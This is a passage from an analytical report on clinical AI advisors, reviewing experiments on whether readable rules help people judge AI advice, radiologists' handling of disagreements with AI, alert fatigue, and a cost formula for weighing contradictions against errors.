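Clinicians' professional training affected how much they gained when advice was withheld. Wrong scores lowered the accuracy of nurse practitioners and physician assistants by 18 points, and hiding the scores restored 13 of those points. Physicians lost 10 points and regained only 2. Both groups missed needed treatments about 10 points more often when the model deferred than without AI.

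Experience with AI may reduce this last problem. Among clinicians who had used decision support software before, the deferral message raised missed treatments by only 2 points, compared with 13 points among the others. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test these differences formally. If experience is the cause, a hospital introducing an advisor that abstains should expect the most missed treatments in the first weeks, before staff have learned what an abstention means.

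## Experiments on whether people can judge advice better from rules

Staff who have learned what an abstention means still have to judge the advice they receive. The break-even calculation showed how much this skill is worth, and readable rules are supposed to give it to them. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, mostly on students and online volunteers.

### Understanding, trust and better decisions

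A rule might help people understand a model, make them trust it, or improve their final decisions. Researchers often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both are behaviors, so a questionnaire about trust can't measure them. Good final decisions don't prove good judgment either, since people who accept all the advice of an accurate system will also do well.

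The break-even formula can separate persuasion from judgment if it has two acceptance probabilities. Let r be the chance that a person accepts a contradiction that is right, and w the chance that they accept one that is wrong. With q again the chance that the advice is right, the net gain per contradiction is

q × r − (1 − q) × w − α

A rule that raises r and w equally persuades people without helping them judge the advice, so it helps only if q is above one half. The invented figures below show the net number of errors removed over 100 contradictions, before reconciliation costs.

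| Effect of the rule | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Errors removed, q = 0.6 | Errors removed, q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule shown | 50% | 50% | 10 | −10 |
| Rule only persuades | 70% | 70% | 14 | −14 |
| Rule improves judgment | 70% | 30% | 30 | 10 |

### Reading a rule set correctly

*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) tested how well 47 Stanford students from a data mining course understood a model for diagnosing diseases. Each student saw the model either as an unordered rule set or as an ordered list in which every rule after the first began with "else if." The students answered ten true-or-false questions about whether certain symptoms were enough to be sure of a diagnosis. In two more questions, they described in their own words which patients the model would give a particular diagnosis.

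| Measure | Unordered rule set | Ordered list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false answers correct | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Descriptions correct | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

A rule in an ordered list applies only if no rule above it matches, and students often forgot this. A physician could make the same mistake with TeamRules, where a negative rule applies only if no positive rule matches.

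The gap probably overstates the effect of the format, because the two groups saw different rules from different algorithms. The average rule in the list had 8.5 conditions, counting the earlier rules that a reader has to exclude, compared with 3.2 in the rule set. If the groups were about equal in size, the time for correct descriptions of the list is based on only about eight answers. Students with the rule set also made mistakes, such as explaining only one rule for a disease that had several.

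Rules aren't always the easiest format to understand. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared a decision tree with a list of weights, which show how much each feature counts toward the result. The 340 participants predicted a neural network's answers about wine or mushrooms, or changed one feature to reverse an answer. Weights helped most with wine, where the features had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the pattern was less linear. Having to remember the explanation instead of reading it made participants' predictions less accurate with rules, but not with weights.

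An advisor that shows the matching rule with its advice avoids this memory problem. But when it gives no advice, a physician who wonders whether any rule applied has to remember the rule set or look it up.

Neither study asked people to decide whether the model was right. A student can know exactly when a rule recommends "diabetes" without knowing how often that recommendation is wrong.

### When a rule persuades

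*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, with 45 people each, that measured understanding, persuasion and decisions separately. Healthy participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes, and software advised them to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw rules that gave the deciding factor and the threshold at which the advice would change. Another saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had been right and one where different advice had been right. A third group saw no explanation.

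The first experiment tested understanding. People who had seen rules were better at identifying the factor behind the advice, but no better at predicting the advice in new situations. They also felt they understood the software better than people without explanations did. Across all participants, this feeling barely correlated with how well they could predict the advice.

In the second experiment, a third of the advice was wrong. For example, the software called for more insulin above 31 degrees Celsius, when the correct threshold was 26. Participants learned whether their decisions were correct in 18 practice cases, so they could have discovered that the software's threshold was too high. But both rules and examples led people to follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and neither significantly improved their decisions.

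With about 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The evidence that rules persuade people is also weak. The difference between rules and no explanation was barely significant, and only after van der Waa and colleagues excluded one person in the rule group who had followed just a third of the advice.

### Overlooking a visible mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people notice a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. People can inspect such a model as easily as a set of rules. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions, and the model used either two features or eight.

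In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its answers. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, although following either model more closely would have made people more accurate. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

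The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the strange layout. In their third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model. Those who then saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth experiment, a message pointing out unusual apartments almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights.

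These results favor the order of events in TeamRules, where the physician records a diagnosis before seeing any advice. A single matching rule is also less to read than eight weights. But removing a disadvantage doesn't necessarily provide a benefit, and people in these experiments were never clearly better at catching mistakes when they could see the weights than when the weights were hidden.

### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

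Much of the earlier support for explanations came from studies in which the AI was far more accurate than the people using it. In one, people working alone recognized fake hotel reviews 51 percent of the time, the AI 87 percent, and people given the AI's advice and explanations 75 percent. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that persuades people to accept more of its advice will improve their results.

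In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed this advantage by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers either to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a written argument for an answer to a logic question.

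On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone 84 percent. Together they were right 89 percent of the time when the AI showed only its confidence and 88 percent when it also explained its answer. No kind of explanation, including those written by experts, made the teams significantly more accurate than showing confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

The averages combined two opposing effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the answer. In a sample of participants' own accounts, 42 percent of those with explanations mentioned using them, 5 percent to check the AI's reasoning and another 9 percent to skim the text.

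Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw explanations did about 5 percent better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on this task and learned to rely on it less. Rules may therefore help experts, who may know enough to recognize a bad one. If so, rules would help least where a physician is weakest, which is where TeamRules gives most of its advice.

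### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments don't establish that rules improve judgment either. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 179 people decide on loan applications with an AI's prediction, before and after seeing an explanation. Each person saw rules, the importance of each feature, or a change that would have reversed the prediction. The researchers told some people that the AI was 96 percent accurate and others that it was 63 percent. Both the stated accuracy and the type of explanation significantly affected decision-making, measured by correct decisions, agreement with the AI and confidence. But an effect on agreement or confidence wouldn't show that rules improve judgment, and each person judged only four loans. Chae and colleagues also cite a stock trading experiment in which rules improved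 decisions only when the AI was highly accurate, which would also happen if the rules only persuaded people to follow the AI.

Rules can also raise trust. In *Explanation format does not matter* (2025), people's average score on a trust questionnaire rose from 56.4 to 59.9 after they received rules, and it also rose with visual and written explanations. But opinions of rules are mixed. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants found rules useful and easy to understand, and 12 complained that the rules came without reasoning.

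*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured the two acceptance probabilities directly. People who were wrong at first switched to a correct AI suggestion about half the time, and people who were right at first switched to a wrong one about a third of the time. If those rates held for yes-or-no advice with α at 0.1, contradictions would need to be right 52 percent of the time to break even. They would need to be right about 62 percent of the time for someone who accepted the same overall share but couldn't tell good advice from bad. People's ability to judge advice is therefore useful, but these rates don't show how much of it comes from the explanations.

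In the most favorable recent result, from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary sentences raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers warn against concluding that the explanations helped people recognize good advice. A rough calculation from their published estimates supports this warning, because the difference between the two effects could also be due to chance. The explanations may just have made people a little more willing to accept any advice.

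None of these experiments gave experienced professionals advice from a rule set that sometimes abstains, so the best available evidence on the rules in TeamRules is indirect. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that displaying a rule will reduce errors.

### Teaching people when to rely on a model

Rules can also describe the AI advisor rather than recommend a diagnosis. Such rules identify the kinds of cases in which people should use or ignore the AI's answer. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) taught people these rules before they started work.

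The main task was to detect traffic lights in blurred road photographs. The researchers first recorded how 25 people did this with and without AI. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar photographs on which people relied on the AI too little or too much. A language model described each group, for example as uncongested highways at night. In the training, participants judged a photograph from each group and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then saw the group's description, a recommendation to use or ignore the AI, and how accurate people and the AI were on that group.

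The researchers tested about 50 people in each group. They repeated the experiment with multiple-choice exam questions, and they showed some participants the matching recommendation beside each case.

| Support | Traffic lights, accuracy | Traffic lights, time per case | Exam questions, accuracy | Exam questions, time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.5% | 5.4 s | 52.8% | 30.6 s |
| AI only | 77.2% | 7.8 s | 75.0% | 23.6 s |
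| AI after training | 82.6% | 5.9 s | 74.4% | 21.0 s |
| AI after training, with recommendations | 79.9% | 7.6 s | 73.7% | 22.9 s |
| AI with recommendations, no training | 81.4% | 8.7 s | 69.8% | 29.5 s |

Training raised accuracy on traffic lights by a significant 5.4 percentage points over AI without training, and by 4.1 points over no AI. Other participants, who practiced on cases chosen by a different algorithm and received feedback but no descriptions of the groups, reached 80.4 percent. The 2.2-point gap between the two kinds of training could be due to chance, so some of the benefit may have come from practice rather than the rules.

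On the exam questions, training had no effect on accuracy. The AI was 20 points more accurate than people alone, and people who used it without training already did slightly better than the AI alone, so training had less room to help. Recommendations without training lowered accuracy by about 5 points, though this difference could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Training also made people almost two seconds faster per photograph, but displaying recommendations during the task added most of that time back. Mozannar and colleagues' results therefore suggest that a hospital might do better to teach physicians an advisor's strengths and weaknesses once than to remind them on every case. The lessons need careful design, because people don't easily find such patterns themselves. In the researchers' earlier work, only half of participants could accurately describe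 when the AI was strong or weak, and those who could made better decisions.

Written information can also make people too cautious. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people did a fast-paced surveillance task with an AI teammate. Some first read documentation about the AI, some practiced with it, and some had no preparation. Those who read the documentation adopted good strategies fastest, but they avoided risks so much that they couldn't reach high scores. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with practice.

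### Auditing, editing and justifying rules

Even if rules don't improve the decision about an individual patient, they can be useful before anyone receives advice and after the decision. Before the software reaches the clinic, an expert has time to audit it by reading the whole model. The pneumonia case is the best evidence for auditing, because doctors could see the dangerous rule about asthma before any patient was at risk. The apartment experiments also support it. Most users overlooked how a weight of $350,000 per bathroom would affect the predicted price of an unusual apartment, but an auditor looking for errors could predict that one from the weight alone.

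Lakkaraju's students succeeded at reading a short rule set, which suggests that experts could audit one too. A long set would be harder. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations and repeated variables slowed people down and made them less satisfied. Overlap between rules, which Siala and colleagues found to be common, would add to the difficulty. TeamRules has no penalty for extra rules, so a developer who wants an auditable rule set should add one.

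An audit of the rules also doesn't cover the boosted-tree models that determine when TeamRules abstains. One partial remedy is to train a decision tree to imitate a black box, as in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017). The method chooses extra training examples for the parts of the tree that most need them. An auditor could then read an approximation of the abstention policy, but the original models would still determine when to abstain, and the tree's output could differ from theirs for a particular patient.

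The evidence that editing rules improves decisions is much weaker. Lakkaraju and colleagues left correction by experts to future work, and none of the experiments above let people edit a rule and then measured whether decisions improved. It is easy to delete a faulty rule or change its threshold, and to predict how the rule set's recommendations will change, but an expert might remove a correct rule because it looks odd. A hospital should therefore test an edited rule set on patients with confirmed diagnoses, as it would a new one.

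Rules also help people explain their decisions to others. Participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of what ordinary users want from AI explanations, thought rules suited both conversation and written reports. This is practical, since most of Lakkaraju's students could describe a diagnosis correctly in about 30 words. Length is again a problem, because the *EUCA* participants found that long rules lose their simplicity, but one objected that a short rule for identifying a bird "could apply to so many other birds."

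A rule is also only part of a justification. Participants in the insulin experiments said the rules gave no causal reason for the advice. A physician can write in a patient's notes that Rule A matched because the patient is over 55 and has chest pain during exercise. Another doctor can check both facts, but the physician still has to explain why those facts point to heart disease in this patient rather than a strained muscle.

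## The measured cost of disagreement in hospitals

A physician who checks a rule, rejects it and writes down why uses time that another patient needs. The reconciliation cost α represents that time and effort. Researchers who simulate experts choose its value, but measuring it requires watching or timing professionals at work. Most AI tools that radiologists use give no readable rules, but studies of these tools still show what experts do when software disagrees with them.

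### Three departments in one hospital

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports on ten months of fieldwork in a large American teaching hospital. The researchers observed 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours, documented over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews.

Three departments each used a different tool. Chest radiologists looked for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, on CT scans. Breast radiologists read mammograms, and pediatric radiologists judged the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays. In all three, the radiologist formed an opinion before looking at the tool's result, as in TeamRules. The tools were neural networks that provided no explanations for their results, and in each department the radiologists disagreed with them in most of the cases the researchers saw.

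The chest radiologists investigated these disagreements by zooming in on the marked spot, scrolling through neighboring images, changing the contrast and looking at earlier scans. When the tool showed one of them three possible nodules he had not flagged, he rejected one and added the other two to his findings. The radiologists thought the extra time was worthwhile because the tool sometimes caught a nodule they had overlooked. They also valued agreement, which the TeamRules accounting treats as having no effect. When neither they nor the tool found a nodule, they felt surer of the result.

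The breast radiologists mostly glanced at the marks and dismissed them. Each typically evaluated over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on the average case. Over several years they had seen the tool mark so much scarring and harmless calcium that they regarded it as one more step. The absence of a mark was no more useful to them. If a radiologist was worried about an area, she would not cancel a biopsy just because the tool had not marked it.

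The pediatric radiologists had been enthusiastic about their tool, which matched specialists' judgments of "normal" or "abnormal" more than 95 percent of the time in published tests. But the tool reported bone ages such as 11 years and 8 months, while the radiologists matched each X-ray to textbook standards one year apart. When the ages differed, the radiologists could only look again at the same X-ray and textbook, and they rarely changed their minds.

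Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to investigate a disagreement with a tool if they are short of time, if the tool seems no better than they are, or if they have little other evidence to check its advice against. A readable rule would help most with the lack of evidence, but it wouldn't give a breast radiologist more time. The researchers expect explanations to make a tool easier to engage with, but not to make people willing to engage with it.

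Unlike timing measurements, fieldwork of this kind shows what resolving a contradiction involves, but it doesn't show how many minutes each one took. The researchers had no long-term record of the patients' health, so they couldn't tell whether the breast radiologists were right to dismiss the marks. The departments also differed in disease, type of image and tool, so the study can't isolate why only one of them engaged with its tool.

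### Reading times with and without AI

In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2023) timed 11 radiologists at a South Korean hospital as they read 18,680 chest X-rays. For two months the radiologists could see the AI's results, and for another two the hospital hid them. The average reading took 13.3 seconds with AI and 14.8 seconds without it.

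The whole saving came from X-rays on which the AI found nothing abnormal, where the average reading time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. When the AI found an abnormality, readings took 18.6 seconds with AI and 18.4 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The radiologists also read fewer abnormal X-rays in the months with AI, perhaps because they could see the AI's scores in their work list and pick the easy cases. If the mix of normal and abnormal X-rays is held constant, the overall saving falls to about 1.2 seconds.

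A study of health screening, *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, found instead that the median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds after the clinics introduced AI. Shin and colleagues point out that these clinics used an older version of the same software and saw a different mix of patients.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that varied whether 227 professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The average case took 2.8 minutes, and seeing the predictions added about 4 percent, or roughly seven seconds. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a mammography experiment in which reading times hardly changed.

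The largest time savings come from newer tools that draft the whole report. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes an experiment in which five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without such drafts. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) describes another experiment, in which drafts cut reading time by about a quarter. A draft saves writing, and the radiologist may see it before forming an opinion, so these savings are little help in estimating how much time a contradiction adds.

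| Source | Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Chest X-rays, general hospital | 14.8 s | 13.3 s |
| *Concordance rate of radiologists* | Chest X-rays, health screening | 14 s | 19 s |
| *ESR Essentials* | Mammograms | 146 s | 149 s |
| Health Imaging | Chest X-rays with drafted reports | 34.2 s | 19.8 s |

All of these figures combine agreements and contradictions, so none measures α. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 X-rays with AI. On 90 of them the AI agrees and saves 2 seconds each, and on the other 10 it contradicts the radiologist and adds 15 seconds each. Total reading time falls by 30 seconds, even though every contradiction added time.

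The Korean study comes closest to separating the two, but an abnormality found by the AI doesn't necessarily contradict the radiologist, who may have seen it too. The researchers also excluded every reading longer than 51 seconds, about 12 percent of the total, as an outlier. Some of those readings were probably interrupted, but others may have involved the difficult disagreements that α is supposed to account for.

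In one part of the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists judged the same 50 cases first without AI and then with it, so contradictions can be identified. But both the advice and having already seen the X-ray affect how long the second reading takes. A cleaner method would be to record the first diagnosis and, in cases where the AI contradicts it, show the advice in a random half and withhold it in the rest. The difference in average completion time between the two groups would be the number of minutes a contradiction adds.

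### Disagreement in the records of 117,000 scans

Hospital records can cover far more cases than an experiment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 117,063 scans that checked for blood clots in the lungs, all from a hospital system that introduced AI between 2019 and 2022. The AI marked each scan yes or no for a clot, and a yes put an orange alert on the radiologist's screen.

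The final reports disagreed with the AI on only 3.3 percent of scans. About half of these disagreements were alerts that the radiologist rejected, and the other half were clots that the AI had missed. Disagreement was much more frequent in the fieldwork, partly because the studies counted different things. The records contain one yes-or-no answer per scan, whereas a nodule detector can mark several spots on one scan, and an age in years and months will almost never match a yearly standard exactly.

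The records also contain only the radiologist's final answer. A radiologist who saw no clot, read the alert and changed the diagnosis counts as having agreed all along. The rate of contradictions, which α multiplies, could therefore be well above 3.3 percent, and the records can't show how far above.

The timings have a similar problem. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis was 3.57 hours before the AI was introduced and 3.72 hours afterward, but this includes waits for the scanner and in the queue. If 3.3 percent of scans each took an extra five minutes, the average would rise by about ten seconds, well within the comparison's margin of error of several minutes.

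The records are better evidence on how acceptance changes. Radiologists rejected 30 percent of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12 percent by the second. They may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them, and these differences lasted for years. This supports estimating acceptance for each person, as TeamRules does.

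Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also measured how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to see the image behind it. Radiologists who did this for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91 percent of positive findings. Those who rarely looked and those who looked at nearly half both agreed with 81 percent. The researchers suggest that those who rarely looked bypassed the alerts and those who looked at nearly half examined them critically, much like the breast and chest radiologists in the fieldwork. Radiologists can therefore reject alerts at the same rate while putting in very different amounts of effort.

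Radiologists finished their reports 26 minutes sooner on average when they looked at an alert than when they didn't, but the median difference was 1.4 minutes. A few very long delays probably account for most of the average difference, so this doesn't show that looking at an alert saves time.

### Accuracy with AI advice

Time spent on contradictions is worthwhile if diagnoses improve. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. The radiologists moved their estimates toward the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. It did improve when they were given the patient's clinical history.

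The average hid both gains and losses. The predictions helped when the AI was confident, mainly when it was nearly certain that a disease was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both came largely from the same X-ray, so they counted the shared evidence twice. The same double counting causes errors in the standard formula for combining two judgments.

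These results support withholding uncertain predictions. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. That would replace much of the advising with deferral, a larger change for a hospital than hiding some advice.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, reanalyzed data from 140 of these radiologists to find out who benefited. They measured error as the gap between a radiologist's estimated probability of disease and the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all conditions, the effect of AI ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. Years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and previous use of AI did not predict who benefited.

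The radiologists' skill without AI didn't predict how much AI helped them. Measuring skill and benefit on the same cases can make AI appear to help the weakest radiologists most, because some of them did badly partly through bad luck and will tend to do better on those cases the next time, with or without AI. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, the clear relationship disappeared.

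A hospital that wants to fit an advisor to each physician should take the same precaution, and it can't substitute a résumé for measurement. The finding doesn't rule out personalized advice, because TeamRules looks for particular groups of patients that a physician misdiagnoses, and a physician's overall error rate is a poor guide to those groups. Experiments like this one can establish cause because the researchers control who sees the AI, but the patients' care was already over, so the answers couldn't affect it.

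### Rules that interrupt prescribing

Clinical alerts are a much older form of rule-based advice. Patient-record software checks each prescription against rules such as "if the patient takes drug A and the physician orders drug B, warn of an interaction." Experts usually write these rules by hand, and the same rules apply to every physician. A drug alert is a contradiction in the sense used for TeamRules, because it warns against an order the physician has just entered.

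Physicians dismiss most alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites override rates of 49 to 96 percent. Their own study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, over three and a half years.

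Physicians accepted about 0.2 percent of the drug alerts, or around one in 500, and nurse practitioners accepted 0.9 percent. If dismissing an alert takes five seconds, a physician spends about 42 minutes dismissing alerts for each one accepted. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of reminders.

Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit went with a 30 percent lower acceptance rate. Suppose a clinician accepts 30 percent of reminders when each visit brings two, and the rate falls by 30 percent with every reminder added:

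| Reminders per visit | Acceptance rate | Accepted per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 21% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 15% | 0.59 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.51 |

Beyond three reminders per visit, each additional one would reduce the number the clinician acts on. Clinicians in the study typically received 3.2. This calculation assumes that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance, but the study compared different clinicians. Those who received more reminders may also have had sicker patients, for whom a routine reminder was less urgent. The researchers adjusted for this as far as their data allowed.

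Other evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. In their own data, clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts, so a heavy workload alone doesn't explain the overrides. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not steadily decline over time. In an earlier study, though, the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

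Repetition was more clearly associated with lower acceptance. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Acceptance was 10 percent lower for every additional five percentage points of repeats among a clinician's reminders.

These clinicians worked outside hospitals, but hospital staff report similar problems. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British hospital study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. Alerts can also come at the wrong time. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant described dismissing an alert about a patient's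 resuscitation status because they had opened the chart for another purpose.

### Hiding alerts that physicians would ignore

If physicians override nearly all alerts of some kind, a hospital could train a model to predict the overrides and hide those alerts. The same review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems*, reports that single-site studies have shown the feasibility of software that learns how each prescriber responds and suppresses alerts accordingly. Feasibility means that the software can run and reduce the number of alerts, but it doesn't establish that patients are as safe as before.

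A filter can predict overrides with high accuracy and still hide every alert that physicians would have accepted. When physicians accept 0.2 percent of drug alerts, a filter that hides all of them would predict the physicians' response correctly 99.8 percent of the time.

Like the fixed acceptance cutoff in the 2022 version of TeamRules, the filter would also ignore what an accepted alert is worth. Suppose an alert about a dangerous interaction is correct 10 percent of the time, and physicians accept it 5 percent of the time whether or not it is correct. Preventing the reaction is worth 100 times as much as avoiding a needless change of prescription, and α is a tenth of a needless change. The expected net gain from showing the alert is

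0.05 × (0.10 × 100 − 0.90 × 1) − 0.1 = 0.355

The alert is worth showing even though physicians override it 95 percent of the time, but a filter that hides any alert with a predicted override rate above 90 percent would remove it.

Ancker and colleagues note that overrides are frequently justified, but that ignoring an important alert can lead to serious harm, including death. Bedside monitors have the same problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found that 30 of 48 studies of alerts reported mainly negative effects. Staff who faced constant false alarms began to ignore alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was deteriorating, and a few wards turned them off. Showing every alert can therefore also cause staff to miss a vital one.

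Before using a filter, a hospital could run it in the background while staff still see every alert, and have pharmacists review the alerts it would have hidden. They should look for missed harm, since another physician's override doesn't prove that an alert was useless. Even if pharmacists find no vital alert among 1,000 of these, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, or 300 vital alerts a year in a hospital that hides 100,000 alerts annually. The hospital should therefore exempt the most dangerous interactions from the filter.

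Ancker and colleagues recommend removing repeated alerts. This is a more cautious way to reduce the number of alerts, because the clinician has already seen the warning once, but the software would need to show it again if the patient's condition changed. Removing repeats would also suit TeamRules, which keeps no record of its earlier advice and could contradict a physician about the same patient at every visit.

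### Directing radiologists' effort by risk

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could determine which mammograms need the second reader. It randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. These radiologists also used the AI as decision support while reading.

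In an early safety analysis of 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.1 when they didn't, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later figures of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, and a 44 percent reduction in reading workload. Standard double reading of 100 mammograms takes 200 readings. A 44 percent reduction leaves 112, enough to read every mammogram once and about 12 of them a second time.

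Gommers and colleagues published the final results for about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, and standard reading detected 73.8 percent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

Directing radiologists in this way differs from withholding advice. An advisor that abstains leaves the physician's work unchanged and saves only the time the physician would have spent on a disagreement. The Swedish program saved the second radiologist's entire reading, before anyone had disagreed. The AI also scored every mammogram instead of abstaining on some, and fewer radiologists read those with low scores.

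As a randomized trial, MASAI gives the strongest evidence here on patient outcomes. But it compared two complete workflows, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the scores used to allocate readers and how much from the advice during reading. The published results also don't separate out the time spent on contradictions. The savings depend on local practice too. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that double reading never became common in the United States because of its cost, so most American clinics have no second reading to save.

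Studies in Germany and Britain suggest that the benefits extend beyond Sweden. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and did not recall more women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully correct for. The British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, used a simulation on old mammograms to estimate that replacing the second reader with Google's system would cut reading time by 32 percent. When the researchers ran the system at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, they found that its threshold needed resetting for the new images. An advisor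 would need the same adjustment, because a badly set threshold changes how often it contradicts people.

### From minutes to alpha

None of these studies provides a value for α. A hospital that can't say how much physician time it would give up to avoid an error can calculate α in money instead:

α = (minutes per contradiction × value of a minute) / cost of a wrong decision

If a contradiction takes four minutes to settle and a minute of the radiologist's time is worth $4, each contradiction costs $16. The $4 figure is invented but plausible, since Agarwal and colleagues paid $7.50 to $13 for cases that took 2.8 minutes on average. The table shows how α changes with the cost of an error. The last column applies the break-even formula to a radiologist who accepts half of all contradictions, assuming both kinds of error are equally costly.

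| Cost of one wrong decision | α | Contradictions that cost as much as one error | Advice breaks even if it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 0.2 | 5 | 70% of the time |
| $160 | 0.1 | 10 | 60% |
| $1,600 | 0.01 | 100 | 51% |
| $16,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 50.1% |

When errors are expensive, the time it takes to consider advice rarely justifies, on its own, withholding advice that is more likely right than wrong. If a miss costs $16,000 and a false alarm costs $800, a warning needs to be right only about 5 percent of the time to break even.

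The simulations of TeamRules used values of α up to 1. At $16 per contradiction, an α of 0.5 means that a wrong decision costs $32. That is implausibly low for a missed cancer or a missed blood clot in the lungs, but it might be realistic for a small error that someone will correct at the next appointment. A minute can also be worth much more than the radiologist's pay. If a disagreement takes four minutes and delays an emergency patient, and the hospital values each minute at $40, every α in the table becomes ten times as large.

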